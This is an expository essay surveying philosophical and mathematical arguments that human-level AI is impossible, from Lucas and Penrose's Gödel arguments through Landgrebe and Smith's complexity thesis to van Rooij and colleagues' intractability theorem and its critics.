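Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the formal system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts Lucas's answer that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the system's Gödel sentence. But finding the sentence is easy, since Gödel's method is mechanical, and it is harder to see that an enormous set of rules will never lead to a contradiction. Benacerraf concluded that he might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

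People also have blind spots. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this hardly shows that their minds work on different principles from his.

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that nobody could ever solve. He knew that his theorems didn't prove the first option, but he favoured it on philosophical grounds, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer.

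### Penrose's version, and mathematicians who make mistakes

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose offered a new argument that does not require anyone to inspect F, and he restated it in a reply to his critics (Penrose 1996). Suppose I am F, in the sense that F contains every method of proof available to people. Those methods are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added. If I am F, then F′ is also sound, and its Gödel sentence is true. I have just worked this out from the assumption that I am F, which is the kind of reasoning F′ should contain. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so I am not F.

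Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument more interesting than the older one, but objected to the premise that we know our own reasoning is sound. He argued that this belief leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if the belief covers only claims that a particular computation will never stop. He imagined a reasoner that accepts such a claim exactly when it is true. This reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, but only because Penrose stipulated that it is never wrong, and we cannot stipulate that about people.

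Mathematicians are sometimes wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was not until 1890 that Percy Heawood showed it was faulty. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that Gödel's theorem applies to human thought only if people are infallible and reason solely by formal rules, and that psychological experiments count against both assumptions. A single undetected contradiction would defeat the argument, since an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence.

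Lucas and Penrose both replied that people correct their mistakes. Lucas pointed out that someone who notices a contradiction gives up one side of it, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove anything. Penrose said that his argument was about what mathematicians can see in principle, and that this ideal lies beyond computation. He conceded that it might seem "not unreasonable" to think that real mathematicians are computational and merely strive for the ideal, but he asked how they could get closer to a standard that no computation can reach.

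Computers can do this too. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet a simple program can run all the others a little at a time and list the ones that have stopped. Every program that stops will eventually appear on the list, so the list keeps getting closer to an answer that no program can give in full. Real mathematicians could improve in a similar way without any non-computable ability.

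Penrose also doubted that evolution would have given people a hidden algorithm for advanced mathematics, since our ancestors had no use for one. He suggested that evolution had favoured a general ability to understand, which he took to be non-computable. But a general *computable* ability to reason would have been just as useful to our ancestors, and their descendants could have applied it to mathematics. He also argued that the makers of robots would know the training procedure, even if they couldn't understand the result, and could work out a formal system from the procedure. Developers of neural networks do know the procedure, and they can read every weight. They therefore know exactly what the network calculates, but they can't tell from this whether its mathematical claims are consistent.

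### Quantum effects in microtubules

Penrose reasoned that if mathematical understanding is not computable, the physics of the brain cannot be computable either. This is a stronger claim than saying the brain is too complex to model. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not support it, because an ordinary computer can in principle solve any problem that a quantum computer can, though it may take far longer. Penrose therefore expects that a future theory uniting quantum physics with the physics of everyday objects will be non-computable. He acknowledged in 1996 that this theory "has yet to be discovered".

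With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the brain uses this unknown physics in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In their account, the proteins enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines several arrangements. The superposition then collapses into a single arrangement in a way that no computation could reproduce, and these collapses give rise to conscious thought.

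Contact with the surroundings soon destroys a superposition, a process physicists call decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that this would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, while the processes of thinking take roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, so even his longest estimate was ten billion times too short. Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different kind of superposition from the theory's. Their calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still at least ten times too short by Tegmark's standard, but they suggested that ions and ordered water around the microtubules might protect the superposition for longer.

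Longer-lasting superpositions would not prove Penrose right. The physicist Stanley Klein objected that Penrose accepted that neurons fire in the ordinary, non-quantum way, and never explained what quantum effects could do to synapses that ordinary processes could not. Finding quantum effects in microtubules would not show that anything non-computable happened there, since the known quantum effects are computable. Chalmers asked why quantum processes should produce consciousness any more than computation does. And if brains do use undiscovered physics, engineers might learn to use it too, so the theory would rule out thinking computers but not other thinking machines.

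### A theorem about trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use Gödel's method to prove something more modest. They consider an AI system that may answer "don't know", and define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- Some group of people *trusts* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

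Their theorem is that no system can have all three. In the simplest version of the proof, the system, A, always answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether a program will stop. Someone writes a program that asks A whether the program itself will stop. If A answers "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so an accurate A has to answer "don't know", and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning to prove that the program stops, and so can solve a problem that A cannot.

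The result also holds for systems that answer partly at random, and a variant covers systems that only estimate probabilities to within 0.25. The result does not depend on programs that might run forever, either. For any time limit, there is a problem that A cannot solve until the time has almost run out, though a person who trusts A can prove the answer in a few lines.

These definitions are much stricter than the everyday meanings of the words. One false answer in a billion makes a system inaccurate, a standard that would disqualify every human mathematician. Failing to solve one contrived problem means a system lacks human-level reasoning, even if it solves every problem that anyone cares about. The person's proof also assumes that A is accurate, which the person need not have proved. A system could therefore stop meeting the definition of human-level reasoning because somebody began to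 trust it, even though nothing inside it had changed.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing for the superiority of human reasoning. The same trick also works on people. Suppose a lamp's controller asks Alice, who never says anything false, whether the lamp will ever go out. If she says yes, the controller keeps the lamp on forever, and otherwise it turns the lamp off. Alice cannot truthfully say yes, but a friend who trusts her can predict that the lamp will go out. A computer programmed to assume that Alice is accurate could predict it too.

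## The argument that the brain is too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith reach a conclusion as sweeping as Penrose's without relying, as he does, on undiscovered physics. As materialists, they accept that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they think nobody can make the mathematical model that a computer would need to match the brain.

### The steps of the argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, count a machine as AGI if it is at least as intelligent as people, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as they do. Slightly shortened, their argument runs:

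1. An AGI must have an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which means writing a program that imitates their behaviour.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
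6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They think the same obstacle rules out a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. Landgrebe's company has nonetheless supplied narrower AI since 2013, for jobs such as handling insurance claims.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They use "impossible" to mean that mathematics itself rules out the models, whatever the state of "the data or hardware or software or human brains". They say only a discovery more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus could change this, and they see no sign of one. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in a revised and expanded second edition. Their October 2026 paper restates it in terms of probability and answers two objections from computer science and physics.

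### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith reserve the word "complex" for systems like the weather, a stock market or an organism. They would call a clock a logic system, however complicated it is, because explicit equations describe how it behaves. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features they use to identify a complex system. Its parts and boundaries change over time, and different kinds of parts interact in different ways. Several physical forces act in it at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and a tiny difference at the start can make an enormous difference later, which physicists call chaos. The 2026 paper relies mainly on the seventh feature, non-ergodicity.

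Landgrebe and Smith don't deny that people can model such systems in part. They say that a machine could at best emulate a mind as a weather forecast emulates the weather, which is only partly. The complexity theorist Paul Cilliers, whom *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) quotes, gave a reason to think no model can do better. He held that complexity cannot be compressed, so an adequate model could be no simpler than the thing it described. Anyone who makes a simpler model has to decide what to leave out, and can never be certain that the missing parts don't matter.

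The brain's complexity is a good reason to expect every model of it to omit something. Whether the omission matters depends on what the model is for. A road map leaves out nearly everything about a city, but a driver can still use it to get to the airport.

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith almost define a complex system as one that nobody can predict. On that definition, step 4 would be true automatically, but calling the brain complex would assume what they want to prove. Rapaport also points out that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on, describe complex systems as "algorithmic" and reject the idea that nobody will ever understand them. The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because "algorithmic" could refer to rules that nature follows step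 by step rather than to programs that anyone could write.

Simon doubts that a healthy brain has all seven features, and says that chaos in particular is debated. He is also unsure that good approximations will stay out of reach as computers grow more powerful. His examples are two NASA missions, DART, which deliberately hit an asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample of one. But the motion of spacecraft and asteroids is unusually easy to predict. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a fairer test. Biologists have mapped the connections between all 302 of its neurons, but still could not model its behaviour in 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of the book. This failure supports Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism about present methods, but it doesn't show whether the obstacle is permanent.

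### A bet that grows on average and ruins most players

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. Someone who rolls a fair die a million times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a million people who each roll a fair die once. If a factory makes equal numbers of dice with a 1 on every face and dice with a 6 on every face, a million of these dice rolled once each will also average about 3.5. But this second process is non-ergodic, because someone who keeps rolling a single one of these dice will always get an average of 1 or 6.

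In the notation of Landgrebe and Smith, a quantity X that changes over time is ergodic when

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side is the average over one history as the time T increases without limit. The right side, E[X], is the average over all possible histories.

They borrow an example from Ole Peters, who studies the same distinction in economics. A player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average of the two factors is

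$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6)=1.05$$

so the mean wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Spread over two rounds, this comes to

$$\sqrt{1.5\times 0.6}\approx 0.949$$

so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

Suppose four people start with £100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of wins and losses over two rounds. They end with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The mean has risen to £110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the mean of all possible outcomes is about 131 times the stake, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has roughly 50p left. Breaking even takes at least 56 wins, which only about one player in seven will get. A few extremely lucky players account for most of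 the mean.

The bet shows that facts about a crowd can badly mislead someone with only one life, but not that non-ergodic processes are hard to model. A two-line program could simulate the bet exactly by tossing a fair coin and multiplying the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. It couldn't predict the next toss, but it could calculate the chance of any level of wealth after any number of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and say that the simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. They are right that a brain has no such short list of rules. But then brains are hard to model for some reason other than being non-ergodic.

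### What past data can guarantee

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to AI through the theory of machine learning. Training makes a network's average loss small on a set of examples. What a developer really wants is a small loss on the cases the network will meet in use, which they write as

$$R(f)=E_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here D is a distribution, meaning the possible cases and how often each occurs, and R(f) is the expected loss of the network f on cases drawn from D. A low loss on the training examples is evidence of a low loss on later cases only if both sets come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human intelligence and its surroundings will always produce kinds of cases that the training distribution lacked, because both are non-ergodic.

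For example, suppose a program has learned from last year's journeys to predict how long it takes to drive to the airport, with an average error of two minutes. If the council then closes a bridge, that figure is no longer a good guide to the program's accuracy. The program can also change the traffic itself, if it sends every driver down the same side street. Saba (2022), reviewing the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* under the same title, describes this difficulty for self-driving cars. Once there are many of them, their behaviour may change the traffic they have to deal with, so no amount of earlier data would be enough.

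The warning about changing conditions is sound, and developers do have to worry about it. But non-ergodicity doesn't imply that the distribution a system learns from will change. In Peters's bet, a player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin's odds are the same in every round, so someone who had watched enough rounds could learn the odds and rely on them. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need separate evidence that the things a mind has to learn keep changing.

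The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that the system will fail. If a bridge closed, a program that had only stored average journey times would be useless, but one that had learned the layout of the streets could remove the bridge from its map and plan another route. Its knowledge of the streets would stay true while the traffic changed, and much human knowledge seems to be of this kind. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on sequences of tokens that were absent from their training, which can be tested with new questions.

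Landgrebe and Smith's original example of a moving target was conversation. In 2019, they argued that an AGI would need to converse as people do, and that no program can because human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically. Each remark changes what the speakers know and want, so the next remark comes from a situation that may never have occurred before. But the Astral Codex Ten reviewer observed in 2023 that language models had already mastered grammar and were making progress with meaning. They reply sensibly to plenty of remarks that nobody has made before, though they may still fall short of a good human conversationalist.

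### What networks can represent

One standard reply to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function f, one without sudden jumps, and a closed and bounded region K of inputs. However small the permitted error ε, some neural network g with a single layer of neurons between input and output satisfies

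$$\sup_{x\in K}\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert<\varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest gap between the network's output and the correct one anywhere in the region. Roughly, each neuron can add a bend to a curve, and with enough bends the network can follow any continuous curve as closely as anyone likes. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, then some network can approximate it very closely.

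Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples will find it. They are right, so the theorem cannot prove that AGI is possible.

They add that the theorem covers a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs, whereas living things face an open and changing world, and that non-ergodicity casts doubt on whether there is a stable function to approximate. These points are less convincing. Eyes and ears also deliver signals within fixed limits, however varied the world outside. If a woman answers "How are you?" differently on Monday and on Friday, her answer depends on more than the question, but it may still be a function of the question and everything that has happened to her. Including the past makes the function much harder to learn, since no two people have the same history, but it doesn't show that the function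 doesn't exist.

### Whether a computer could simulate the physics

The other reply starts from physics. The Church-Turing thesis, from the 1930s, is that a computer of the kind Turing described can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in theory simulate a brain and do whatever the brain does.

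Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture, and they deny that it would help. Running the simulation would require the brain's Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system changes, and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. Nobody has these or any way of measuring them. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can find all this out, but they explicitly don't claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody did.

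That is a strong answer to anyone who expects engineers to copy a brain particle by particle, but it changes the argument. In 2022 they said that mathematics ruled out the models, regardless of any shortcomings in data or in human brains. One of their examples of such an impossibility was the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve. In 2026 they write of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, and say they don't think the human mind can create the mathematics required. These limits on measurement and human ingenuity are the kind of shortcomings they had set aside. Rapaport had already objected that the book showed AGI to be impossible only in practice and with present techniques, and their newer wording fits his description better than their own. Saba, who finds much of the book convincing, also says that mathematicians might yet discover what is missing.

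Landgrebe and Smith's remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast an open world. But the same is true of the person whose brain it is. If a computer exactly simulated a taxi driver's brain and received the signals the driver's eyes and ears would send, it would handle the closed bridge as well as the driver does. It would not need to forecast next month's traffic, because the driver can't do that either.

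### Does a machine need to copy a brain?

The claim that AGI requires emulating the human brain is the weakest part of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith discuss AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that outplayed people at the board game Go without imitating the human brain. They answer that Go has fixed rules and a narrow range of possible situations. That explains why success at Go doesn't prove that a machine could be good at everything, but it gives no reason to think that such a machine would have to resemble a brain.

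Rapaport distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same results as a person by any method, from an emulation, which also goes through the same steps. He says most AI researchers need only a simulation. Human intelligence also covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within it, rather than match a particular brain.

Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. This is slightly unfair, because their technical requirement is that a model be "adequate and synoptic". Simon (2024) explains in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that such a model makes predictions accurate enough to be reliable in the context where somebody needs it. But Rapaport quotes them as saying that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would match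 them at driving, even if nobody could prove it would never crash.

Simon's review contains a different objection, which he explains with hurricanes. Meteorologists may never be able to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can still build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, the brain's complexity might prevent anyone from making an exact copy of a particular person, which would be a problem for people who hope to live forever as software. An engineer who wants an AGI only has to make a new intelligent system. The unpredictability of individual brains therefore doesn't rule out such a machine, though Simon admits that his argument doesn't prove one is possible.

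Saba questions whether anyone needs a model beforehand. Programmers can write a program that rewrites itself as it runs, and a computer can run it even though no general method can predict what every such program will do. Training is a more familiar example, since developers produce networks whose abilities they cannot work out in advance. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, although nobody wrote its equations by hand, and that it will be inadequate like any other. That reply relies on their claim about changing distributions, so their argument depends much more on that claim than on the difficulty of writing equations for a brain.

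The Astral Codex Ten reviewer notes that people build things they don't understand, and suggests that perhaps complexity doesn't prevent anyone from making an intelligent machine but does prevent its makers from ever proving that it is safe. On this reading, Landgrebe and Smith's evidence supports nearly the opposite of their subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

NCOR Wiki's *WhyMachines* page collects responses to the book, including reviews and a 2024 symposium, all from before the second edition. The core argument has not changed, so the reviewers' objections apply to that edition too.

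### How people cope with what they have never seen

Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2026 that a human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what intelligence is. Simon had already asked what it means to cope with such processes. People don't predict hurricanes or stock market crashes well, and computer models, though flawed, are among their best tools for dealing with hurricanes. If rough models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if coping requires something better, people don't meet that standard.

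Brains come to new situations prepared. A taxi driver who finds the bridge closed has never seen this particular traffic jam, but she has years of experience with streets, signs and other drivers, and a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years. All of that preparation is finite and in the past. If a finite past can never prepare a learner for a changing world, she should be as helpless as the program. Since she isn't, either the world stays similar enough for experience to be useful, in which case a machine might use it too, or brains have some further ability that machines lack.

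Landgrebe and Smith choose the second answer, but they say little about what the ability is beyond tracing it to the complexity of the whole organism. They point out that intoxication and disease can disrupt thought by disturbing only part of the brain. This shows that human thought depends on many parts working together, as an aeroplane's flight does, but not that every other design would need the same parts.

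Simon considers whether a machine might at least have to be complex in their sense, and sees no clear reason why a digital system couldn't be. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and the resulting patterns may have all seven features inside the simulated world. Neural networks show some of them during training, when their weights keep changing and a small difference can lead to a different result. Complexity also cannot be the whole explanation of intelligence, because a hurricane is a complex system and isn't intelligent.

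## The argument that human behaviour cannot be learned from examples

Landgrebe and Smith say that training cannot prepare a machine for a world that keeps changing. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and their colleagues make an argument that would apply even if the world never changed and engineers had perfect data. They agree that a program could in principle behave like a person, but claim that finding such a program by learning from examples would take far too long. A draft of their paper was circulating by August 2023, and *Computational Brain & Behavior* published it in September 2024.

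### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AGI, by which they mean a system with human-like or human-level cognition. Dr. Ingenia can keep collecting examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. For instance, if your chess opponent storms out of the room, you might go after him to ask what is wrong. The examples contain no errors, bias or irrelevant details. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and knows that a suitable program exists. Real engineers train models on whatever text they can collect from the internet, so van Rooij and colleagues reason that if Dr. Ingenia's task is hopeless, the real engineers' task must be too.

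They call the task AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia has a memory limit, K, and a way of drawing examples from a distribution, D. The goal is to find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}[A(s)\in B_s]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

Here s is a situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how complicated the situations are. The notation s ∼ Dₙ means that a situation of this length is drawn at random from D. A(s) is what the algorithm does in that situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. The left side is therefore the probability that the algorithm does something human-like.

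On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat this. The remaining symbol, δ(n), allows for an unlucky set of examples, since Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed some of the time. Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but for large n they must stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

If there are 16 possible behaviours and a person might show any of four, random guessing would be human-like 25 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², the algorithm passes with a score of 25.01 per cent.

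### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and intractable if no method does. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². For an input of size 100, n² is 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish.

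Suppose a host has a list of conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol", and wants a guest list that meets them all. Checking a proposed list is quick, but finding one that works may be much harder, because 100 possible guests allow 2¹⁰⁰ lists. This is a version of satisfiability, or SAT, a problem in the class NP, which roughly contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

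A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on this belief when they call a task "provably infeasible".

Even if the belief is true, it only rules out a fast method that works in every case. Many cases are easy, such as those where each of the host's conditions mentions at most two guests. The condition "Ann or Bob", for example, means that if Ann stays away, Bob has to come, and a computer can quickly trace the chains of such consequences. The conditions conflict only if, for some guest, inviting her would force the host to leave her out and leaving her out would force the host to invite her. So a host who has heard that SAT is NP-hard still doesn't know whether this particular party will be hard to plan.

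### How the proof works

The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to an abstract puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives examples, each consisting of a string of n zeros and ones and a label that is either 0 or 1. It also receives a size limit, k, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program no larger than k gets every label right, or no program of that size is right with a probability above

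$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}}$$

where δ is now just a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 100 and δ is ½, this ceiling is about 50.1 per cent. The computer has to say whether a perfect program exists or whether every program is stuck near chance.

These possibilities are very different, yet no fast method can reliably determine which is true unless the general belief about NP is wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues take this result from Hirahara, whose *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, something computer scientists had been trying to prove since about 1990.

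Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its examples to M, treating each string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour.
3. Test the algorithm that M produces on new examples. Do this many times and keep the best algorithm.
4. If the best algorithm clearly beats 50 per cent, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that every program is stuck near chance.

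If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some probability of finding an algorithm that beats chance. Even if this probability is only 1 in 100, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If every program performs near chance, M cannot find a better one however often it runs. Running M repeatedly would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution exists, M cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

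### Decoys

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so can only be a "decoy", which may look like a mind but does not behave like one. They argue that because developers finish training in a practical amount of time, the trained system cannot have solved AI-by-Learning and must miss even its very low pass mark.

They say the same of systems meant to reproduce one broad human capacity, such as language, reasoning or perception. They also don't expect engineers to succeed by building a mind in pieces, because making and joining all the pieces quickly would be a fast method for making the whole. The Dutch trade publication Computable wrote that there would never be enough computing power to create AGI through machine learning.

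It is hard to believe that current language models fall short of such a low pass mark. Suppose the possible behaviours are all the strings of 50 letters and spaces. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so random typing would almost never produce a reply that a person might give. A chatbot that replied sensibly to one message in ten would beat chance by almost ten percentage points.

Van Rooij and colleagues allow that engineers might succeed in "trivially simple situations", and their theorem concerns what happens as n grows, so strictly speaking no finite test could refute it. But an ordinary conversation isn't trivially simple. They tell anyone impressed by an AI's likeness to people that "you are not testing it critically enough". That may be true of many tests, but it would take better tests to show it.

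Van Rooij and Guest also have a reason for calling these systems decoys that doesn't depend on the theorem, which is that predicting something doesn't require explaining it. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they point out that people could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them by the moon's gravity. This is a good warning to psychologists who want to use language models as theories of the mind, but it concerns explanation rather than performance.

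### Whose behaviour does the theorem describe?

Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples in polynomial time.

Step 2 depends on this change. The step gives M an arbitrary puzzle, but a method that is excellent at learning human behaviour might be useless at arbitrary puzzles. The contradiction follows only if M works "regardless of the distribution", as the paper's appendix says. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce. Guerzhoy says computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves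 write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that a standard definition of learning requires a learner to master every function in a class, whatever the distribution of its examples. That is a sensible way to study learning in general, but a chatbot developer has a narrower problem. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, most human sentences roughly follow a grammar, and the scenes people react to contain edges, surfaces and objects. A learner can ignore any pattern that doesn't fit these facts.

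According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her colleagues imply that it matters that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample in polynomial time. He cites the paper and an August 2023 post by van Rooij on X. He replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since it would still allow, for example, a distribution in which people usually speak in strings of random characters.

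His criticism also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia has an easier job than real engineers. Perfect data and a low pass mark make the job easier, but having to cope with every distribution makes it harder. Failing to cope with every distribution wouldn't show whether real engineers could cope with the particular one they face.

### The same proof applied to photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with labels such as the name of an animal. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to classify these photographs well. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply if Dr. Ingenia wanted to learn ImageNet's labels instead of human behaviour. If the proof shows that machines cannot learn human behaviour, it also shows that they cannot learn to label ImageNet photographs, which they have already done.

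The proof does not take into account how broad a task is, so it gives no reason why it would apply to the whole of human behaviour and not to photographs. This is a problem for anyone who defends it by saying that ImageNet is narrow, while human behaviour covers everything people do. Van Rooij and Guest themselves grant that AI systems may match people on "well-circumscribed tasks". Guerzhoy calls it a remote possibility that learning ImageNet really is intractable and the engineers were lucky, and says that the same argument would apply to tasks that are certainly tractable, such as judging whether an image is bright or dark.

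A single artificial neuron can learn to label images by their brightness. Suppose each black-and-white image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and its label is 1 if the average brightness is above 128 and 0 otherwise. The neuron can follow this rule if it gives every pixel the same weight and has the right threshold. Training on examples can find weights close to these because brightening any pixel moves the total in the same direction, and an image that closely resembles a bright one is usually bright too. After enough examples, the neuron will label new images correctly, apart from a few close to the threshold.

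The same images could instead be labelled with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a file into a short string of zeros and ones. A secret key is added to each image before the function is applied, and the first digit of the result is the label. Anyone who has the key can compute the label in a fraction of a second, so a short, efficient and perfect program exists here too. But if one pixel changes from 70 to 71, about half the digits in the result change, and the label is as likely to flip as to stay the same. A learner without the key could see a million labelled images and still have only a 50 per cent chance of labelling the next one correctly. The learner could try to guess the key, but a key of 256 binary digits has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

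Both rules fit the proof's definition of D, because a computer can quickly generate labelled examples of either. According to the theorem, no fast method can learn every such rule, and the hash illustrates why. The theorem doesn't establish whether human behaviour is more like the hash or like brightness.

Even the claim about the hash assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, say it is still an open question whether such functions would have to exist even if NP problems were hard in typical cases, not just in the worst ones.

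The online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Guerzhoy and says that this branch of mathematics has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because it is mainly about fully general solutions. But the hash labels do pose a practical limit, because neither a person nor any future chatbot is likely to guess them without the key, however much text developers give the chatbot.

*Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) points out that a machine can also imitate behaviour it cannot predict, because a language model doesn't always give the same next token. If a friend tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants, a model cannot predict his choice tonight, but it can behave just like him by giving each restaurant a probability of one half.

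### Inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the examples equally well. The "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning imply that all learners perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A learner can still be much better than others on the problems people care about if its bias suits those problems.

Krizhevsky's network had a bias of this kind because it was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. A detector that covers a three-by-three square of pixels needs nine weights, whereas a neuron connected to every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image needs 10,000. The design works well on photographs because an ear looks much the same in the top left corner as in the middle, but it would not help with the hash.

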